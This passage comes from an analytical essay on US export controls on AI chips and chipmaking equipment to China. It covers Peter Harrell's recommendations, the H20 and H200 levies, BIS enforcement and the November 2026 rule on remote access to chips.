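The H20 is strong evidence against that reading, at least for Nvidia. The company had just lost two products made for China to a rule change, and it then made a third. It may have reasoned that modifying an existing chip would cost little compared with the revenue from even a year or two of Chinese sales. Goujon and Kleinhans were right that the rules would catch up. The Commerce Department barred H20 sales to China in April 2025, though it reversed the decision that summer.

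Even so, the redesigned chips got worse for Chinese buyers. The H800 scored 15,832 and the H20 only 2,368, so the revision cut the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China by about 85 percent. The loss is smaller for customers who want to run a finished model rather than train one, because running a model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is very fast. For training, though, the second rule was much tighter than the first, which is the best evidence that Harrell is right about revising the rules.

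### Less warning

Harrell's first remedy is to shorten the time between when a control is announced or signalled and when it takes effect. He gives the example of Huawei, which saw the 2020 restrictions coming and stockpiled Western chips, including a two-year reserve of the most important American ones, according to a Nikkei Asia report he cites. He also points to China's rush to buy equipment before the Japanese and Dutch controls in 2023, when its purchases reached a near-record $40 billion, according to a Bloomberg report he cites.

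Harrell adds that the benefits of stockpiling fade as companies use up their stocks. This applies to Huawei's chips, which were used up as the company put them in products, but much less to lithography machines, which can produce chips for years if engineers maintain them. Stockpiled equipment is therefore the more serious problem, and the allies' failure to restrict servicing makes it worse.

Companies commenting on the 2022 rule told BIS that longer delays before rules take effect would reduce confusion and improve compliance, whereas Harrell wants shorter ones. BIS agreed that longer delays can have these benefits, but said a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The 2023 rules generally took effect after 30 days, but Goujon and Kleinhans report that the limits on the most powerful chips took effect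 on October 23, six days after the announcement. By comparison, the Dutch announced their controls in June 2023 and allowed a grace period until January 1, 2024.

The US government is already close to Harrell's standard on formal delays, so most of the warning China still gets comes from signals that new rules are coming. Beijing knew long before October 2023 that an update was coming, and American officials briefed their Chinese counterparts on it. The administration also said that it expected to revise the rules every year. If buyers know that new limits arrive each autumn, they can stock up beforehand. Such warning is hard to avoid under Harrell's other advice, because regular revisions and negotiations with allies both give China notice. Officials could at least vary the timing and bring new limits into force as soon as they publish them.

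### Compliance, tracking and sanctions

Harrell's model for enforcement is the work that the US Treasury and the big international banks did after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. They spent years improving checks on customers and building systems to spot and stop suspicious payments. He wants a similar long-term effort on export controls, with stronger compliance by companies, better exchange of information with the government, and more resources for BIS and the other offices involved.

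The comparison between chip distributors and banks is useful, but it overstates a bit how much distributors can know. A bank sees its customer's payments every month and can notice when the pattern changes, while a distributor may deal with a buyer only once and know nothing about where the goods go after the first sale. Companies would need help from government investigators to trace the goods further.

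Those investigators are scarce. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million a year to cover hundreds of categories of technology. It cites reporting by *The Information* on at least eight networks smuggling AI chips to China, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. Allen told the House panel that BIS's budget had fallen in real terms since Russia invaded Ukraine, while its job had become much harder. CNAS (2025) argues that enforcement will fail if it stays reactive, and recommends that BIS staff work routinely with the intelligence agencies.

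BIS has become more active since Harrell testified. In early 2026, it imposed a series of large penalties, almost all for sales to SMIC, according to Kharon (2026), a firm that sells compliance information. The penalties should make other exporters more careful, but they followed long investigations and do not recover the machines that SMIC has been using in the meantime.

Harrell suggests tagging sensitive goods with devices that report their location and contain a "kill switch". He thinks that over time these could make it much harder for Russia to obtain aircraft parts or for China to acquire chipmaking equipment covertly. Chipmaking equipment is a sensible place to start because the machines are few and very expensive, and the manufacturer's engineers often have to visit them anyway. AI chips are small and numerous, and a smuggler could throw away a tag on the outside of a server. Tracking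 for chips would have to be built into the product, and Harrell's testimony does not explain how that might work.

Harrell proposes sanctions on sellers outside the American-backed controls, and he would extend them to the institutions that facilitate their sales. The precedent is President Biden's order of December 2023, which let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that helped Russia buy dual-use goods. Harrell thinks the order had a useful effect, because China's exports to Russia seemed to fall modestly in early 2024 after rising for most of 2023. He had only a few months of data, though, and he acknowledged that many of the exports were continuing. The threat might still work well against a chip reseller's bank, since most banks would give up one customer to keep their access to dollars.

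### What Russia shows about chips

Much of Harrell's case for better enforcement rests on Russia's example, particularly the import figures in the Kyiv School of Economics' January 2024 report. Russia had much less warning of the controls it faced than China had of the Japanese and Dutch controls, yet its imports still recovered much of their decline. A short delay before controls take effect is clearly not enough if enforcement is poor afterwards.

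The same report examined about 2,800 foreign components that experts recovered from Russian weapons in Ukraine. Western firms accounted for 95 percent of them and Chinese firms for about 4 percent. Harrell concludes that better compliance by Western companies and action against smuggling could matter at least as much as pressure on suppliers in third countries such as China.

The figures do not quite establish this. They identify the company behind a component, not the person who sold it to Russia, and Harrell says that many of the components were probably made in third countries, including China, and passed through networks of middlemen. Some may also have been in Russian warehouses before the war. A component with a Western label could therefore have reached Russia through careless Western sales or through resale by a Chinese trader unknown to the manufacturer. Pressure on third countries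 would be the better remedy in the second case.

He also mentions President Zelensky's statement in December 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence saw a "deceleration" in Russia's defence industry. He adds that Russia has bought drones and shells from Iran and North Korea. Both fit his view that the controls hurt Russia, but a country using so much ammunition might well have bought more abroad even without them.

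Chips for training AI should be easier to control than most of what Russia was buying. A missile needs a handful of components, many of them ordinary parts that distributors sell worldwide, so a small smuggler can supply a weapons factory. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips from very few designers, and someone has to house, power and maintain them together. The 29 percent fall in Russia's imports of critical components therefore probably underestimates what good enforcement could achieve against large AI data centres. It is a better guide to enforcement against small military users, such as a weapons laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips.

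## Costs, results and what the controls cannot do

Harrell told the commission in 2024 that the stronger enforcement he wants would cost American companies money. A company that spends millions of dollars on compliance cannot spend that money on research, and one that loses a foreign market will not build an American factory to serve it. Harrell also warned that if Washington acts alone too often, foreign manufacturers will have a reason to design American parts out of their products. That would hurt American suppliers and weaken the controls, since US jurisdiction over foreign goods depends largely on the American technology in them.

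Compliance may be getting harder. Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement more and engaging less with industry.

Harrell thinks officials should weigh these costs carefully but not exaggerate them, because failing to impose controls can be costly too. He cites studies by Bloomberg and the Atlantic Council, among others, to argue that a war over Taiwan would probably do trillions of dollars of economic damage. But he does not estimate how much the controls reduce the chance of war, which the comparison requires. If a war would cost $10 trillion, the figure in the Bloomberg study's title, then controls that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 billion. Harrell gives no evidence that the chip controls reduce the risk even that much. They could even increase it, since China would have less to lose from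 the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories if it could not buy their best chips.

### How much business is at stake

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade group, estimates that China accounts for about 29 percent of world chip sales. Harrell accepts that losing such a market would damage most firms, but he thinks the figure overstates the loss. Factories in China put many of these chips into electronic products for export. If assembly moves to another country, the chip sales will move with it. In the 2024 ChinaTalk interview, he put China's share of the world economy at 16 to 18 percent. If China bought chips only in proportion to its economy, its share of sales would be roughly 40 percent lower.

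This is a good argument about phone and laptop chips, but it doesn't apply well to the chips that the October rules restrict. Chinese companies mostly buy AI chips for their own data centres, so those sales would not move abroad if assembly did. Nvidia gets roughly 13 percent of its revenue from China, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

Harrell also expects many sales cut off from China to move to other markets, and for AI chips this is the better argument. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast on which Harrell was a guest, that until at least the middle of 2025 Nvidia had a buyer for every chip it could make (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). A ban costs Nvidia little in those conditions. But if demand elsewhere weakens, as Winter-Levy thought Nvidia might fear, losing China will hurt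 the company much more.

The industry and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reply that losing sales in China weakens American firms, because those sales help pay for research and a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from a Chinese rival instead. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) warned that America "cannot repeat 5G", the mobile technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier.

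US officials had tried to limit this damage. CSIS lists protecting American revenue as one of three reasons the controls let companies keep selling less advanced chips to China. According to Winter-Levy, critics of looser controls also argue that China already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on replacing foreign chips and will not spend less because it can buy a few more from Nvidia. They are probably right about government spending. But Chinese chip designers also need demanding customers who will tolerate early faults and help fix the software, and the controls give them those customers.

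Better measurement would help settle such arguments. Harrell wants Congress to have Commerce set up an economics unit at BIS to estimate the costs of controls, including how markets are likely to adjust. The unit would be modelled on the Office of the Chief Economist that the Treasury's sanctions office created in 2023. In December 2026, however, BIS was facing budget cuts, and Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes growing opposition to the cuts from both parties.

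### Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

In August 2023, ten months after the first rule, Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. The processor was well past the rule's limit for logic chips, so the phone was an embarrassment. Douglas Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry, found that loose licensing of equipment sales had helped make the phone possible.

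Licensing was permissive even for sales to Huawei. Nikakhtar told ChinaTalk that about a year and a half after listing Huawei, officials began judging most applications case by case, which she said means approving more than 99 percent of them. Her interviewer mentioned a report that BIS had granted about $350 billion in Huawei waivers over five years.

The Mate 60 is therefore better evidence of flaws in how officials ran the controls than of flaws in the controls' design. It is also weak evidence about AI chips, which are much larger and so harder to make without defects.

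In 2025 China was still making few AI chips. Winter-Levy cited a Trump administration estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 a year, far fewer than Nvidia. He added that nearly every Chinese AI company had publicly named the shortage of advanced chips as its main constraint. Janet Egan of CNAS said on the same podcast that China could not make a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H20, partly because it could neither make nor import the necessary high-bandwidth memory. She also mentioned reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to use Huawei's chips and run into serious problems.

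By mid-2026 Huawei was building factories in Shenzhen to produce 7-nanometre chips commercially, perhaps as early as that year, according to *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion article that draws on a study in *American Affairs*. TSMC was already using a 7-nanometre process for Nvidia's A100 in 2020, so Huawei would still be about six years behind in manufacturing, which fits Harrell's expectation of delay. According to the article, China's makers of chipmaking equipment have also matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago. This is more worrying for Harrell's case, which depends on products that China cannot readily make itself, and chipmaking equipment is the most important of them.

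Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give an idea of how much depends on this. The figures below show American computing power as a multiple of that available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 17 | 5 |
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |

The United States would have the same fivefold lead under strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production as under the looser policy with slow growth. Over a few years, controls on chipmaking equipment could therefore matter as much as controls on the chips themselves.

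### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the gap at three to six months, according to Built In. His figure was an estimate, and he was campaigning to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China. But even a gap twice as long would look small beside the sixfold American lead in computing power that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 without stricter enforcement.

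This is partly because Chinese developers have had more American technology than the rules were meant to allow. Egan said DeepSeek is generally thought to have trained its models on Nvidia chips that either reached China before the controls really took effect or were smuggled in. Chinese companies could also legally rent controlled chips in foreign data centres until November 2026.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, probably helps as well. It takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

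Better chip controls could reduce both smuggling, which is a failure of enforcement, and the renting of chips, which relied on a loophole in the rules. They could not stop distillation, which requires access to the American model and only modest hardware. The gap between models is so poor a measure of what the controls achieve that it probably understates what they would achieve if companies couldn't get around them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips, together with efforts against distillation, could widen the gap through 2027. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

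Harrell's main concern is China's army, and commercial models are only an indirect guide to the army's AI capabilities. A weapons laboratory may need few chips, and it can use an open model that a commercial company has already trained.

### Fifteen percent

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, including the H20. Trump had first asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent. Some career officials at BIS learned of the arrangement from the news.

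Harrell objected to the government taking a share of the revenue from H20 sales more than to the sales themselves. On the Lawfare podcast he said it was "basically impossible to understand this rev share as serving a national security purpose". If the chips are dangerous, giving the Treasury a share of the price does not make them safer. The government could instead have required a weaker chip or restricted who could use it. He thought Trump had accepted the argument that the H20 was an old chip and that it was better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and had then seen a chance to raise some money.

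Harrell also said, in a comment quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that the deal "creates perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve sales that undermine national security. The sums were small for a government. Winter-Levy guessed the government would receive hundreds of millions of dollars, though 15 percent of the roughly $15 billion in sales he mentioned would be more than $2 billion. Harrell's concern would become more serious if the government extended the charge to more goods and began to count on the income.

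Harrell said that outsiders did not know exactly what Nvidia had agreed to. If the payment was a condition of the licence, he thought it was probably illegal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids Commerce to charge a fee in connection with export licences. The Constitution also bans taxes on "articles exported from any state". He thought the government might respond that TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so only the design leaves an American state, and a design may not count as an article, but that a challenger should probably win anyway.

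But courts would probably hear a challenge only from a company that had applied for a licence and been told to pay. Nvidia had little reason to sue, since it had just chosen to keep 85 percent of its Chinese revenue rather than none. Harrell expected a lawsuit only if the government began charging other exporters.

He said less about whether China should have the H20 at all. He deferred "on all things AI" to Egan and Winter-Levy, who argued that the chip would help China run advanced models. TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), a summary of another interview that month, reports that he treated the question as contested and argued that the levy undercut its own rationale by making American chips more expensive than Chinese ones. That effect depends on whether Nvidia passes the levy on to buyers, and on the Lawfare podcast he noted that Nvidia's margins on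 such an old chip would be very high even if it absorbed the 15 percent.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump extended the H20 deal's approach to the H200 at a rate of 25 percent, and he imposed the charge by proclamation on January 14, 2026. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's.

The new rules allow sales only if a laboratory in the United States tests samples of the chips and the Chinese buyer has procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A seller may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. CNAS (2026) calculates that this would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. That is more than four times as many AI chips as the administration thought Huawei could make in a year.

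The testing requirement also changes the legal argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, the government collects the 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for security review. This makes the charge look less like the export fee that Harrell considered illegal. But the chips now leave the United States for China, so the government can no longer argue that they were never exported from an American state. According to a 2026 Lawfare analysis, the charge is still an illegal fee.

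### The November 2026 rule

While Washington was licensing more sales, it had left other routes open. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that in May 2026 Commerce acknowledged, for example, that its suspension of the AI Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for more than a year. The Biden administration had introduced the rule, a worldwide licensing system, in its last days.

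On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule that restored the earlier requirements and tackled renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its main parts, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds the thresholds and exemptions:

- Suppliers need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12 million.
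- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The 12 million threshold equals about 758 H100s. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a model for many customers, but not the many thousands needed to train one of the largest models. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

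The rule is close to what Harrell recommended in 2024. It applies to Chinese companies in third countries, and it took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it. But his view that officials can start narrowly and close gaps as they find them is harder to defend here, because the October 2023 update did not address renting and the gap stayed open for three years. Rhodium Group also recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation of the Singapore firm Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

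The rule is in some tension with the H200 policy. Egan had argued in 2025 that renting chips to Chinese firms through trusted American cloud companies was safer than selling them, because Washington could cut off the service later. By December 2026 the government had restricted the rentals but had not withdrawn the H200 licences. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said at the end of November that controls would tighten if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), and promised "necessary measures" in response.

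### What Harrell says chip controls cannot do

Even when he praised the chip controls in 2024, Harrell told the commission that they were not a strategy for China as a whole. The Chinese army also depends on aircraft, sensors and other technologies in which the US government had done much less to find chokepoints.

Extending the approach would be difficult. In aerospace, for example, Harrell concedes that American controls without allied ones would often shift sales to other Western companies while doing little to slow China. He hopes European anger over China's support for Russia's arms industry may make joint controls possible, and he backs a proposal for a senior envoy to negotiate them.

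He also told the commission that export controls matter less in the long run than investment and innovation in the United States and allied countries. Controls cannot "prevent China from obtaining a technology that China simply invents first". Wessner likewise argues for pairing narrow restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

By September 2026 Harrell was testifying about industries in which China is already strong. He told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese internet-connected vehicles had grown from a few percent of new sales in Europe and other open markets to between 20 and 25 percent in two years or less, and he saw a similar danger in humanoid robots. He recommended restricting such imports before they become established in the American market, and investing at home to give American buyers alternatives.
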